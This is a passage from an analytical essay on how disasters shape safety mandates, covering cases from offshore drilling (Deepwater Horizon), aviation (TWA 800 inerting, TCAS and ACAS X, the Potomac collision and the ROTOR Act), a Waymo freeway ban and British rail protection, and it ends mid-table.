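On April 20, 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed for 87 days from the well, 5,000 feet below the surface. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to seal the well in an emergency, had failed, and no company had equipment standing by to stop a leak at that depth.

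BP, which owned most of the well, had to improvise. Engineers lowered a large steel box over the leak, but it clogged with ice-like crystals. Pumping heavy mud into the well also failed. In July they attached a *capping stack*, a new set of valves that fits on top of a damaged well, and closed it on the 15th. They then watched the pressure, because an unexpectedly low reading could mean that oil was escaping sideways into the seabed. The pressure settled at about 6,600 pounds per square inch, low enough to worry them. A government scientist's model showed that an intact well could produce that reading, so they kept the valves closed.

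At the end of May, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. A federal judge blocked the order in June because he thought the department had not justified such a broad ban. The department issued a new suspension on July 12, citing doubts about the safety of drilling, the lack of equipment to contain a blowout, and the shortage of spill-response resources while the leak continued.

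The department lifted the moratorium on October 12, after tightening its rules on well design and blowout preventers. But in November it told companies they must show they could get containment equipment to a leaking well. It approved no new wells of the kind it had suspended until February 28, 2011, so in practice the stop lasted about nine months.

During those months, the industry turned BP's improvised device into a standing service. In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion to a shared containment system. An interim version, ready in February 2011, could work in 8,000 feet of water and handle up to 60,000 barrels of oil a day. A second group, organized by the contractor Helix, offered equipment that had helped at the BP well, and Noble Energy used that group's system to qualify for the first permit. In 2012 regulators had the larger group lower a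 capping stack to a wellhead under nearly 7,000 feet of water as a test.

A stop like this creates a different incentive from a technology-forcing rule. Railroads kept running trains while they worked on positive train control, and Congress could extend their deadline. Oil companies could not drill new deepwater wells until the equipment existed, so each month of delay cost them money. The moratorium also hurt people who had no say in it. A government study in September 2010 estimated that it had temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast.

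This happened quickly in large part because of BP's earlier work. A capping stack is made largely of parts that the industry already used in blowout preventers, and by July one had worked on a real well. The moratorium turned a working prototype into equipment on call, which is much easier than inventing something. It did less to prevent blowouts. The department did not issue a broad new rule on blowout preventers until 2016.

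### TWA 800 and the fuel tanks that kept flying

On July 17, 1996, a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. Air-conditioning units under its nearly empty center fuel tank had warmed the remaining fuel, and the vapor ignited. The NTSB thought a short circuit had probably sent excess voltage into the tank through the fuel gauge wiring, but could not be certain.

The FAA ordered inspections and wiring changes rather than ground the 747. The model had flown for more than 25 years, and many other Boeing and Airbus jets also had heated center tanks. Grounding all of them would have removed a large part of the world's airline fleet, with nothing to replace it. In 2001, the agency told manufacturers to review their tanks for anything that might cause a spark.

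In December 1996 the NTSB had also asked for measures to prevent flammable vapor, including *inerting*, which replaces some of the air in the tank with nitrogen so that a spark cannot start a fire. Like the 787's enclosure, inerting would protect the plane even if nobody found the original fault. Military aircraft already used it, but their systems were too heavy, expensive and unreliable for airlines. Advisory committees of industry and government experts concluded in 1998 and 2001 that inerting would cost billions of dollars more than it was worth.

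FAA engineers then reconsidered the assumptions behind those estimates. Military systems aimed to reduce the oxygen in a tank from the normal 21 percent to 9 percent. The FAA's tests showed that 12 percent was enough for an airliner at low altitude. The difference greatly reduces the nitrogen a system has to supply. If the incoming gas mixes evenly with the air in the tank:

oxygen left (%) = s + (21 − s) × e^(−v)

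The variable s is the percentage of oxygen in the incoming gas, and v is the amount of gas supplied, measured in tank volumes. If the incoming gas contains 5 percent oxygen, lowering the oxygen in the tank to 9 percent takes about 1.39 tank volumes, while lowering it to 12 percent takes 0.83, or 40 percent less.

The second change was in how the airplane made the gas. The engineers passed compressed air from the engines through bundles of hollow fibers, whose walls let oxygen escape faster than nitrogen. This avoided the extra compressors in earlier proposals, which were heavy and broke down. The FAA also decided that the system needed to protect only the heated center tank, and that an airplane could fly for a few days with the system out of order, so airlines would not need a backup.

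A prototype inerting system flew on an Airbus A320 and a Boeing 747 in 2003. The FAA proposed a rule in 2005 and issued it in July 2008, estimating the cost at roughly $100,000 to $300,000 per airplane. The rule was a performance standard that limited how much of the time a fuel tank could contain flammable vapor, but inerting was the practical way to meet it. Airlines had until the end of 2017 to finish retrofitting their existing passenger jets.

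That was 21 years after the crash. In March 2001 the center tank of a Thai Airways 737 exploded at a gate in Bangkok, killing a flight attendant. The explosion might have killed many more people if boarding had begun. But a mandate in 1997 would have required much worse equipment, at a cost the FAA would have had difficulty defending. The crash started the research that made inerting affordable, but nobody had a strong reason to hurry without a stop or a deadline.

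### Waymo's freeway ban

Regulators faced a similar choice over robotaxis in 2026. Waymo's driverless cars had been carrying passengers on California freeways since November 2025, and on May 18 some of them drove into active construction zones. The company paused freeway rides. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars after they had entered such zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). It changed the software and began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July.

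The problem also recurred on November 5, when three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, which it said would let it "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

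None of the November incidents caused a collision or an injury, and Waymo's overall record is good. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). An independent study of about 50 million miles found 68 percent fewer crashes (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). But these averages cover all kinds of driving, so we can infer little from them about how the cars behave near road workers on a freeway.

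Waymo filed two recalls in November, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signaled them by hand. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the company had dealt with the hand-signal problem before filing but was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem on November 30. In the meantime, it kept the cars off freeways.

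The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the agency has given no timeline. The public condition is also less detailed than the 787's test plan, and reliability is hard to demonstrate when incidents are rare. Rivers reports 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, or about one every four days. To be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that, Waymo would need about 109 days without an incident, at the same amount of freeway driving. Its test cars still use freeways with specialists behind the wheel, but they probably cover far fewer miles. Staged tests with cones, workers and patrol cars could provide evidence faster, but only for situations the testers think of.

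### What makes a stop likely and short

Regulators stop an activity more readily when people have a substitute. Airlines could replace 50 Dreamliners with other aircraft, and Waymo's passengers could still take slower routes on city streets, where the company gives more than half a million rides a week. The FAA had no such substitute for aircraft with heated fuel tanks. Deepwater drilling falls in between. Existing wells and other suppliers kept producing oil, but rig workers had few other jobs.

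A stop is also easier to enforce when the regulator can identify everything it covers. Aircraft have registration numbers, offshore wells need permits, and one company controls the software in every Waymo. A stop is more expensive when many models and manufacturers share the fault, as with TWA 800, because it covers a larger group.

The length of a stop depends heavily on the test for lifting it. The 787 had a written test within two months, and engineers could run it in a laboratory. For the MAX, regulators kept finding more to check. Some of that delay was worthwhile, because the simulator sessions exposed a hazard that the first software revision would have left in place. Waymo's two pauses show the danger of a weak test, because the company returned to freeways in July with a correction that did not work.

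A single authority can shorten a stop, as the FAA did with the 787, when most other regulators waited for its decision. But it can also be slow to order a stop. If the FAA alone could have grounded the MAX, the aircraft would have kept flying everywhere until March 13. With several authorities, any one can stop the activity in its own territory, but each may set its own conditions for restarting. That is largely why Chinese airlines waited more than two years longer than American ones to fly the MAX again.

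## Do disasters cause these mandates or only bring them forward?

A regulator can order a stop within days of an accident, but a rule that requires equipment usually takes longer to develop, and work on it often began before the accident that made it famous. The table lists the main dates for eight such rules, and its last column describes the state of the technology on the day of the disaster.

| Technology | Working prototype | Written specification | Disaster | Legal requirement (time since disaster) | Full compliance (time since requirement) | Readiness at the disaster |
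|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight recorders, Australia | 1958 | None by 1960 for voice recorders | Mackay, June 1960 | Announced March 1961 (9 months) | About 1967 (6 years) | Data recorder in routine service; voice recorder a prototype |
| Locator transmitters | By 1970 | November 1970 | Oien crash, March 1967 | December 1970 (45 months) | 1973 or 1974 (about 3 years) | No specification |
| TCAS | 1974, as BCAS | 1983 | Cerritos, August 1986 | December 1987 (16 months) | End of 1993 (6 years) | Tested specification |
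| Double hulls | Long before 1989 | Long before 1989 | Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | August 1990 (17 months) | 2015 (24 years) | Routine service |
| Airbags | By 1974 | No single date | None | December 1991 | 1999 model year (about 7 years) | Not applicable |
| Fuel-tank inerting | 2003, for airliners | No single date | TWA 800, July 1996 | July 2008 (12 years) | End of 2017 (9 years) | In military use, but impractical for airliners |
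| TPWS | 1998 | By July 1999 | Southall, September 1997 | July 1999 (22 months) | 2004 (about 5 years) | Not yet on trial |
| PTC, freight network | By 2008 | Incomplete in 2010 | Chatsworth, September 2008 | October 2008 (1 month) | December 2020 (12 years) | Prototype |

In five of the seven cases with a disaster, the requirement came within two years, the period in which Birkland looks for an event's effects. The median delay was 17 months. Compliance took a median of six more years.

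A technology's readiness doesn't explain very well how soon it was required or how soon owners complied. Positive train control was required fastest, within five weeks of the Chatsworth crash, although it was only a prototype on the freight network. Congress could act that quickly because it had a bill ready. Double hulls were already in service, but requiring them took 17 months. Compliance then took 24 years because the law let owners keep using old ships. Compliance with the locator transmitter requirement took only about three years because owners could meet it with units that often failed.

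Seven cases are too few to establish a general pattern. All concern transport, and five of the rules are American. The delays also depend on which accident one counts from. For TCAS, the delay is 16 months from the Cerritos collision, about 9 years from the San Diego collision and 31 years from the Grand Canyon collision.

### What the disaster contributed

A disaster can prompt work on a new rule, speed up one already in development, or be credited with one that came before it.

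TWA 800 is the best example of a disaster that started the work, because it led to the research that made inerting affordable for airliners. The Mackay crash also seems to have led to Australia's voice recorder rule, since the aviation department did not require the recorders before then. But if Australia would have followed the American example anyway, the crash brought its rule forward by only about three years.

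The Cerritos collision sped up a rule that the NTSB already wanted. Without that collision, one of the three midair collisions of early 1987 might have prompted the same decision a year or two later. The Exxon Valdez probably made a larger difference. The United States had failed twice in the 1970s to get double bottoms into an international treaty, and nothing suggests that Congress was about to require them when the ship ran aground.

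Disasters sometimes get credit for rules that already existed. The British government had made the regulations credited to Ladbroke Grove two months before the crash, although the crash did speed up the fitting of TPWS. The transmitter law credited to the loss of two congressmen in Alaska was almost two years old at the time. Even when a disaster did matter, official accounts can leave out the earlier work. The FAA booklet on TCAS states that the Cerritos collision "resulted in a Congressional mandate", but by then the NTSB had been asking for 17 years that collision-avoidance equipment be required.

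### The drug law of 1938

Scholars have made the same kind of claim about laws in general. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, examine the familiar account in which a tragedy outrages the public and politicians respond with a statute. They complain that this account is so widely believed that it has remained "virtually unexamined", and they point out that a law following a tragedy does not by itself show that the tragedy caused it. Their test case is the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938.

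In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a new antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, as a liquid. The solvent was poisonous and killed 105 patients. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995), a medical history, states that Congress passed the 1938 Act in reaction to the deaths. Ballentine, in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), writes more carefully that they "hastened final enactment" of a stalled bill.

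The bill's history supports Ballentine, because both chambers of Congress had voted for some form of the law before the deaths. David Cavers, a law professor who had worked on the bill, recounts this history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The first version reached Congress in 1933. The Senate passed a later version in 1935 and the House passed one in 1936, but that attempt failed because the two chambers could not agree on which agency should police advertising. The Senate passed another version in March 1937.

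The deaths may have changed the law's content more than its date. The company had checked its product only for appearance, flavor and fragrance, and the government could seize it only because it was labeled an "elixir," which has to contain alcohol, and it contained none. Cavers thought it quite possible that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the earlier bills. Within months of the deaths, Senator Royal Copeland, the main bill's sponsor, introduced a separate measure that prohibited selling a new drug until the government had found it not unsafe. Congress added a similar provision to the main bill.

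Some proposals that had been ready for years failed even after the deaths. In March 1938, Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, as many drug companies wanted. Apple growers, who disliked limits on pesticide residues, fought until June for more power to challenge regulations in court. The secretary of agriculture wrote that keeping the old law would be better than passing the bill with the growers' clause.

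This case counts against Kingdon's warning that once a window opens it is too late to start a new proposal. But Congress could write the new provision in a few months because the methods it depended on already existed. According to Cavers, animal tests or even a search of the published literature would have revealed that the solvent was deadly.

### Research on focusing events

In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to learn why some disasters attract more political attention than others. His lecture slides list the factors in his model: news coverage, deaths and damage, the disaster's scope, how many people mobilize to discuss the issue, and their attitude toward existing policy.

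The main result, according to the profile *Thomas A. Birkland*, is that disasters with more news coverage and damage generally got more attention, but the politics of each policy area also made a substantial difference. The model fit earthquakes better than hurricanes, which Birkland attributes to there being more politics around earthquakes. The Exxon Valdez spill ended a 14-year deadlock over oil spill cleanup legislation. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, whose effects were hard to see, had less concrete results in an already polarized debate.

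These findings support the claim about timing only indirectly. Birkland's model explains attention, but a legislature can hold many hearings without requiring anything. The model also does not predict which device a law will require. His later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), is more relevant to the question of readiness, because it proposes that policy improves as officials accumulate experience from earlier events. PTC fits this idea, since the bill that Congress passed after Chatsworth was partly a response to the Graniteville accident.

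*Policy Shock*, the 2017 volume edited by Balleisen and colleagues, contains historical case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. In a 2014 talk about the project, Balleisen listed what separates significant changes from cosmetic ones. One factor was how much work a government had already put into reforms that had stalled. Others were the severity of the harm, whether people felt that it could happen to them, and whether several crises came in a row. He said the process often takes a decade or more, and tentatively suggested that the Deepwater Horizon spill had led only to limited or cosmetic change.

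A government can respond to a disaster without requiring equipment. In another talk from 2014, Jonathan Wiener, Balleisen's co-investigator on the project, listed replacing officials, requiring disclosure, raising penalties, reorganizing agencies and paying for research on new technology. A history that includes only equipment rules leaves out most of these responses, including cases where a government chose one of them because no device was ready.

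International agreements need preparation too, though often of a different kind. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments negotiated two binding conventions, on early warning and on assistance, within five months. They could move this quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts whom both Cold War blocs trusted and staff who could draft treaties. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a nonbinding plan. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then, a negotiating framework already existed and the chemical industry had come to see substitutes as a business opportunity.

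Comparing these cases with Three Mile Island and COVID-19 suggests five conditions for a binding agreement: an established institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, compatible political interests and an available solution. The cases are few and the conditions overlap, so the comparison can't show how much an available solution matters by itself. COVID-19 suggests that having a solution is not enough. Effective vaccines existed within a year, but rich countries bought most of the early supply.

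### Disasters that led to no rule

A study of mandates alone can show that many had a disaster behind them, but not how often disasters lead to mandates. Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in *Policy Shock*, writing that they chose cases in which some regulatory change typically followed a crisis. They mention as possible exceptions American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, which did not produce significant regulatory change, and the Acid Rain Program of 1990, which did not follow a crisis.

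There is a related problem with counting from the last accident before a law. Where accidents are common, almost any law will follow one closely. If accidents happen at random at a steady rate, the chance that at least one occurred in the two years before a given date is:

chance = 1 − e^(−2 × accidents per year)

Britain had six fatal accidents between 1987 and 1996 that full train protection could have prevented, or 0.6 a year. At that rate, a rule issued on a random date would have had about a 70 percent chance of following such an accident within two years, so the fact that the TPWS regulations came 22 months after Southall is weak evidence that the crash caused them. Airliner collisions were much rarer. *TCAS Development and the Federal Role*, part of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1989 study, counts two involving large airliners in American airspace in 15 years, so a rule issued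 on a random date would have had about a 23 percent chance of following one within two years. Coincidence is even less likely for the rule that followed the Exxon Valdez spill, at the time the largest in American waters.

A test of whether readiness makes a mandate more likely has to include disasters that did not quickly lead to a mandate. Four such disasters from the same histories are the Grand Canyon and San Diego collisions, the unexplained 1950 airliner crash in Western Australia and the Amoco Cadiz spill. The first three happened before anyone had a reliable device to require, but double bottoms were already a practical design when the Amoco Cadiz ran aground.

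Including the seven disasters in the table, there are eleven cases. A mandate followed within two years in two of the three cases where the technology was ready, and in three of the eight where it was not. This fits the claim, but chance would produce a difference at least that large about 42 percent of the time. If the Mackay crash counts as a ready case because data recorders were already in service, the counts become three of four and two of seven, and the probability falls to about 20 percent. Neither result is strong evidence, particularly since the eleven disasters are not a random sample.

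Cockpit image recorders also exist without being compulsory. These cameras film the instruments and controls to capture what sound and data recordings miss. The NTSB has recommended them for airliners since 2000, but the FAA has not required them. Pilots' unions object on privacy grounds, much as Australian pilots did to voice recorders in 1960. The better locator transmitters are a similar case, except that aircraft owners objected to the cost. In both cases an organized group resisted, and the accidents killed too few people at once, or were forgotten too quickly, to overcome that resistance.

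Safety technologies can also become compulsory without a disaster. The United States required flight data recorders in 1957 largely because a suitable instrument had become available, so a technology's readiness can affect when a rule is made as well as what it requires. Airbags became compulsory in 1991, after two decades of campaigning and after customers had proved willing to pay for them.

### How well each part of the claim holds up

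The claim that disasters affect timing would be doubtful if regulators had usually fixed the date of a rule before the accident, or if countries that had no accident adopted the same rule at about the same time. Regulators had already fixed the date of the TPWS rule before Ladbroke Grove, and American voice recorders come close to being an example of the second pattern. But Congress acted 34 days after Chatsworth, and the FAA dropped its voluntary policy on TCAS less than three weeks after Cerritos. The evidence that disasters affect timing is therefore fairly good, but in several cases they seem to have brought a rule forward by a few years rather than created one that would never have existed otherwise.

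The claim that governments choose the most developed device is weaker. It would fail if they regularly required unfinished devices or passed over more developed ones, and both have happened. Only TCAS, double hulls and Australia's data recorders clearly had a tested specification or better on the day of the disaster. Australia's voice recorders did not. Britain chose TPWS over a system that was more developed in 1995 because TPWS was cheaper.

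More cases fit the claim if readiness is measured at the date the rule was issued. By then TPWS had a tested specification, and the locator transmitters had a specification that was a month old and included only weak crash tests. But this is a weaker test of the claim, because engineers may have finished the work because they expected a rule.

A looser version fits all seven cases. Engineers had built at least a working prototype before each requirement arrived, though the technology was often not yet reliable enough for everyday use. This includes TCAS I, the simpler device for commuter aircraft, since *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* records that prototypes of every version had already flown. Lawmakers can go further, as they did outside these seven cases with the Clean Air Act of 1970, which set limits that no existing car could meet.

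## Does the first technology required stay in place?

Airliners still carry TCAS, British trains still rely mainly on TPWS, and new tankers still have double hulls, decades after each became compulsory. Airbags changed much faster. Carmakers had redesigned them in almost every new model within two years of a new crash test in 1997. Economists have a theory of why some technologies persist, but it needs additions to cover technologies chosen by law.

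### Path dependence

A process is path dependent if its result depends on the order of early events, including accidental ones. The economic historian Paul David used the typewriter keyboard as his example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the layout that offices owned, so offices kept buying it. Each new user made the layout more useful to the next, and retraining was expensive. David argued that these conditions kept the QWERTY layout in place after a faster one appeared.

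The economist Brian Arthur turned the idea into a model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others B, but every earlier sale makes a technology more attractive:

value of A to a buyer = the buyer's own liking for A + r × number of earlier buyers of A

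The same formula applies to B, and r is the benefit a buyer gets from each earlier buyer of the same technology. Suppose A's supporters prefer it to B by 10 points, and r is 1 point. Once B is more than 10 sales ahead, even A's supporters buy B, and so does everyone after them. The winner depends on which buyers happened to come first, and it may be the technology that would have been worse in the long run.

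A mandate removes chance by giving one technology the whole fleet at once. Several pressures then help keep it there. New equipment has to work with the old equipment other people still own. A regulator has to certify any replacement, which is expensive for the first company that proposes one. Owners who have just paid for a retrofit do not want to pay for another. And if a statute specifies the technology, as American law does with the double hull, the agency cannot accept a rival such as the mid-deck tanker on its own authority.

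The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed David's example in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found little good evidence that the rival keyboard was faster, and argued that a standard may survive because no alternative is worth switching to. By the same reasoning, keeping an old safety device does harm only if a better one exists and is worth its price.

### TCAS III

In the 1987 law that required TCAS II, Congress also told the FAA to set and carry out a schedule for certifying TCAS III, which would advise pilots to turn, not only to climb or descend. Pilots wanted this version. Controllers may keep aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically but at least 3 nautical miles apart horizontally, so a sudden climb is usually more disruptive than a turn. A pilot who climbs or descends also tends to lose sight of the other airplane.

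To advise a turn, TCAS III had to predict how far apart two aircraft would pass:

miss distance = range² × bearing rate ÷ relative speed

The bearing rate is how fast the direction to the other aircraft changes. On a collision course it is zero. In ideal conditions the TCAS antenna could measure direction to within 1 or 2 degrees, but on a real airplane the wings, tail and other antennas reflect the signal. *Maneuvering Aircraft in the Horizontal Plane*, by the Lincoln Laboratory engineers Burgess, Altman and Wood (1994), estimated the resulting errors. On a Boeing 727 with another antenna 4 feet from the TCAS antenna, the typical error in the bearing rate was about half a degree per second. For two aircraft 2 nautical miles apart and closing at 300 knots, that would put the predicted miss distance off by about 2,600 feet.

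The engineers then simulated 50,000 encounters for each of several antenna arrangements. With perfect measurements, TCAS III could have canceled 49 percent of the advisories because the aircraft were going to pass at a safe distance. With two other antennas close by, it could have canceled only 8 percent. In another simulation, the system could not reliably tell whether the pilot had followed an instruction to turn until 7 seconds before the closest approach, which may be too late to give another.

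After reviewing this analysis, the FAA announced in September 1993 that it would no longer support TCAS III. It proposed TCAS IV instead, in which aircraft would send each other positions from satellite navigation and other onboard instruments. TCAS IV never entered service either. Congress had named a successor to TCAS II, but airlines never had one to install, so they kept TCAS II.

### ACAS X

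TCAS II generates its advice from a long list of if-then rules. Katz and colleagues explain that changing one rule can affect the collision risk and the number of alarms in ways that are hard to predict, so even small revisions need extensive analysis. As traffic grew, TCAS II also gave more needless alerts. Around 2010 the FAA began supporting a replacement, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X).

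ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, describes an encounter by the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the last advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. For each combination, the table gives the expected cost of every possible advisory, including none. Engineers compute it in advance:

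1. They assign a very large cost to a collision and small costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.
2. They estimate how likely each next situation is, allowing for a pilot who reacts late and another aircraft that speeds up or slows its climb at random.
3. A computer starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet and works backward. At each step it averages the costs of the situations that could follow and finds the advisory with the lowest total.

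The sensors are never exact in flight, so ACAS X averages the table's entries over all the situations the aircraft might be in, weighting each by its likelihood. It then gives the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

An example with invented numbers shows how this limits needless alerts. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 10 for an advisory. If the chance of collision is 2 percent without an advisory and 0.1 percent with a climb, the expected penalty is 20 points without an advisory and 11 with a climb, so the system advises a climb. If the chance without an advisory is only 0.5 percent, the expected penalty is 5 points, less than the 10 for issuing any advisory, so the system issues none. The table can also lead the system to wait when a distant aircraft is at almost the same altitude, because it may be better to see whether the aircraft will pass above or below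 before choosing a direction.

The Air Current reports that ACAS X on airplanes cuts nuisance alerts by 65 percent and the risk of a midair collision by 20 percent compared with TCAS. Fewer nuisance alerts could bring a further benefit, because many pilots ignore the current ones. The FAA found in 2025 that pilots followed 65 percent of instructions to climb and 70 percent of those to descend.

The FAA approved a technical standard for ACAS Xa in 2020, and in 2022 it stopped accepting applications to certify new TCAS systems. By early 2026 the agency had not certified any commercial ACAS X product. The technology had therefore spent more than five years on the third step of the readiness scale, with a tested specification but no product on sale.

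Certification is part of the reason the first required technology stays in place. Regulators demand more evidence for devices that give instructions to climb or descend, because pilots must respond to those instructions. These devices cost at least ten times as much as those that only show traffic or warn of it. Another reason is that airlines already own a system that meets the legal requirement.

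Compatibility with TCAS has also limited the design of ACAS X. Aircraft with ACAS X will meet aircraft with TCAS for many years, so both systems must use the same method to coordinate which aircraft climbs. ACAS Xa gives the same kinds of advisory as TCAS and stops giving them at the same low altitudes, so that pilots do not have to learn two sets of limits.

Those altitude limits may be out of date. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), engineers set them when TCAS could not distinguish aircraft in flight from aircraft on the ground. Mode S transponders now transmit that information, but nobody adjusted the limits. Some limit may still make sense, because an airplane about to land may be unable to climb or descend fast enough to follow an advisory.

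The delay has probably done little harm to airliner safety. Jets worldwide fly about 75 million hours a year and collide about once every 650 million hours, or once every nine years. Cutting collisions by 20 percent would prevent roughly one every 43 years. This estimate is rough because it is based on very few accidents, and it leaves out helicopters, most of which carry no collision-avoidance system.

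### The Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. According to The Air Current, it was the first midair collision involving a US commercial airliner since the TCAS mandate took full effect in 1993.

TCAS worked as designed. It warned the jet's crew of traffic about 19 seconds before the impact, but gave no instruction to climb or descend, because the aircraft were only about 300 feet above the ground. The helicopter had no collision-avoidance system. In an NTSB simulation, ACAS X would have warned its pilots 73 seconds before the impact. In other simulations, ACAS Xr, a helicopter version still in development, cut the risk of a near collision by more than half without any change to the airplane's equipment,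 according to the NTSB (2026).

The investigators also examined a simpler technology, Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), which has two parts. ADS-B Out transmits an aircraft's satellite position about once a second, and the United States has required it in most controlled airspace since 2020. ADS-B In, which is optional, receives those transmissions and shows pilots the traffic around them, but it does not tell them how to avoid a collision.

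After its investigation, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require:

- ADS-B In, with audible alerts, wherever ADS-B Out is already compulsory;
- ACAS X on new aircraft of the kinds that must now carry TCAS, and as a retrofit on existing ones;
- ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports, once its standard is published.

It also asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely give advisories closer to the ground.

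Congress disagreed for months about how much to require. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which required ADS-B In, but the bill fell one vote short in the House in February 2026. In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act. The NTSB objected to an earlier draft of that bill because aircraft would only need equipment "capable" of receiving the broadcasts, and because the requirement left out military aircraft.

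On December 7, 2026, House and Senate leaders announced a compromise. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also have to carry and use ADS-B In by December 31, 2031. The bill calls only for an FAA plan to advance ACAS X. *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) reports that larger aircraft would need built-in cockpit systems with audible and visual alerts, while some others could use portable receivers. Some operators could get up to two more years for the built-in systems.

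Congress had not passed the agreement as of December 8, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026). ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that lawmakers expected to include it in a large year-end legislative package, probably a bill to fund the government. The FAA would then have a year to propose the detailed rule. Both ADS-B In and ACAS X remain optional until the bill passes.

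The compromise fits the claim that lawmakers require technology that is ready. Congress would require ADS-B In and ask for a plan for the technology that nobody can yet buy. American Airlines already has ADS-B In on more than 300 Airbus jets, and many private pilots receive the broadcasts on a tablet. But ADS-B In is less ready for some aircraft. The NTSB found no built-in equipment available for the type of regional jet that crashed, so manufacturers would have to develop it before the deadline.

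The timing also resembles earlier cases. The NTSB had been calling for ADS-B In since 2008, and negotiators reached agreement 22 months after the collision.

A receiver is less useful when other aircraft do not transmit. The Black Hawk was not broadcasting its position, just as the Piper at Cerritos was not reporting its altitude. The bill therefore narrows the military's exemption from ADS-B Out. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer qualify. Pilots also have to notice what the receiver shows. The Black Hawk's crew probably had tablets that displayed traffic, but the Army had trained them not to look at the tablets at low altitude.

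TCAS would stay compulsory under the compromise. ACAS X needs ADS-B In, so the bill would remove one obstacle to replacing TCAS. But airlines that had just bought ADS-B In might resist paying for ACAS X a few years later.

### TPWS and the European system

In Britain, the passenger groups that opposed TPWS in 2000 feared it would delay anything better. The joint inquiry wanted the European Train Control System (ETCS) on the fastest lines by about 2010. The plan described by RSSB now allows at least 30 years for the change from TPWS to ETCS. It does not cover the whole network and is not fully funded.

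TPWS remains the most common protection system, on about 40 percent of the main-line network. Trains passed signals at danger 288 times in 2023–24, compared with 643 times in 1998–99. RSSB classed 71 of the 288 incidents as potentially significant or severe.

Cost is a large part of the explanation. Estimates in 2000 put the cost of ETCS at £1 billion to £2 billion, but in 2022 the government committed £1 billion to digital signaling on about 100 miles of the East Coast Main Line alone. TPWS also made ETCS harder to justify, because it already prevented many of the same accidents. In the earlier rough calculation, a £1 billion system would save about 71 lives over 30 years, at £14 million each. If TPWS has already saved 50 of those lives, ETCS would save only 21 more, at about £48 million each. The calculation leaves out other benefits of ETCS, such as more efficient running.

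When a safety technology works, there is also less political pressure to replace it. Evans counted no fatal accidents of the kind TPWS is mainly meant to prevent between 2002 and 2019, so no accident like Ladbroke Grove reopened the question. American airliners had a similar period between 1993 and 2025.

TPWS is probably not the main reason for the delay, however, since even the joint inquiry did not expect that cancelling TPWS would bring ETCS any sooner.

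The industry is now considering improvements for the years before ETCS arrives, such as better control of speeding and equipment that spreads sand on slippery rails. RSSB warns that these should not use money meant for ETCS unless they directly support it. But the TPWS equipment is aging and will cost more to maintain as it becomes obsolete, which may eventually be a stronger reason to install ETCS than safety has been.

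### What makes a required technology easier to revise

Whether the first technology required stays in place seems to depend on how quickly people learn about harm, whether the rule tests a result, how long the product lasts, and who can change the rule.

| Technology | How people learn of problems | What the rule tests or requires | How long it lasts | Who can change the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
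| Airbags | Investigation of suspected deaths | Protection of dummies in a crash | New car models every few years | NHTSA | Redesigned in most new models within two years |
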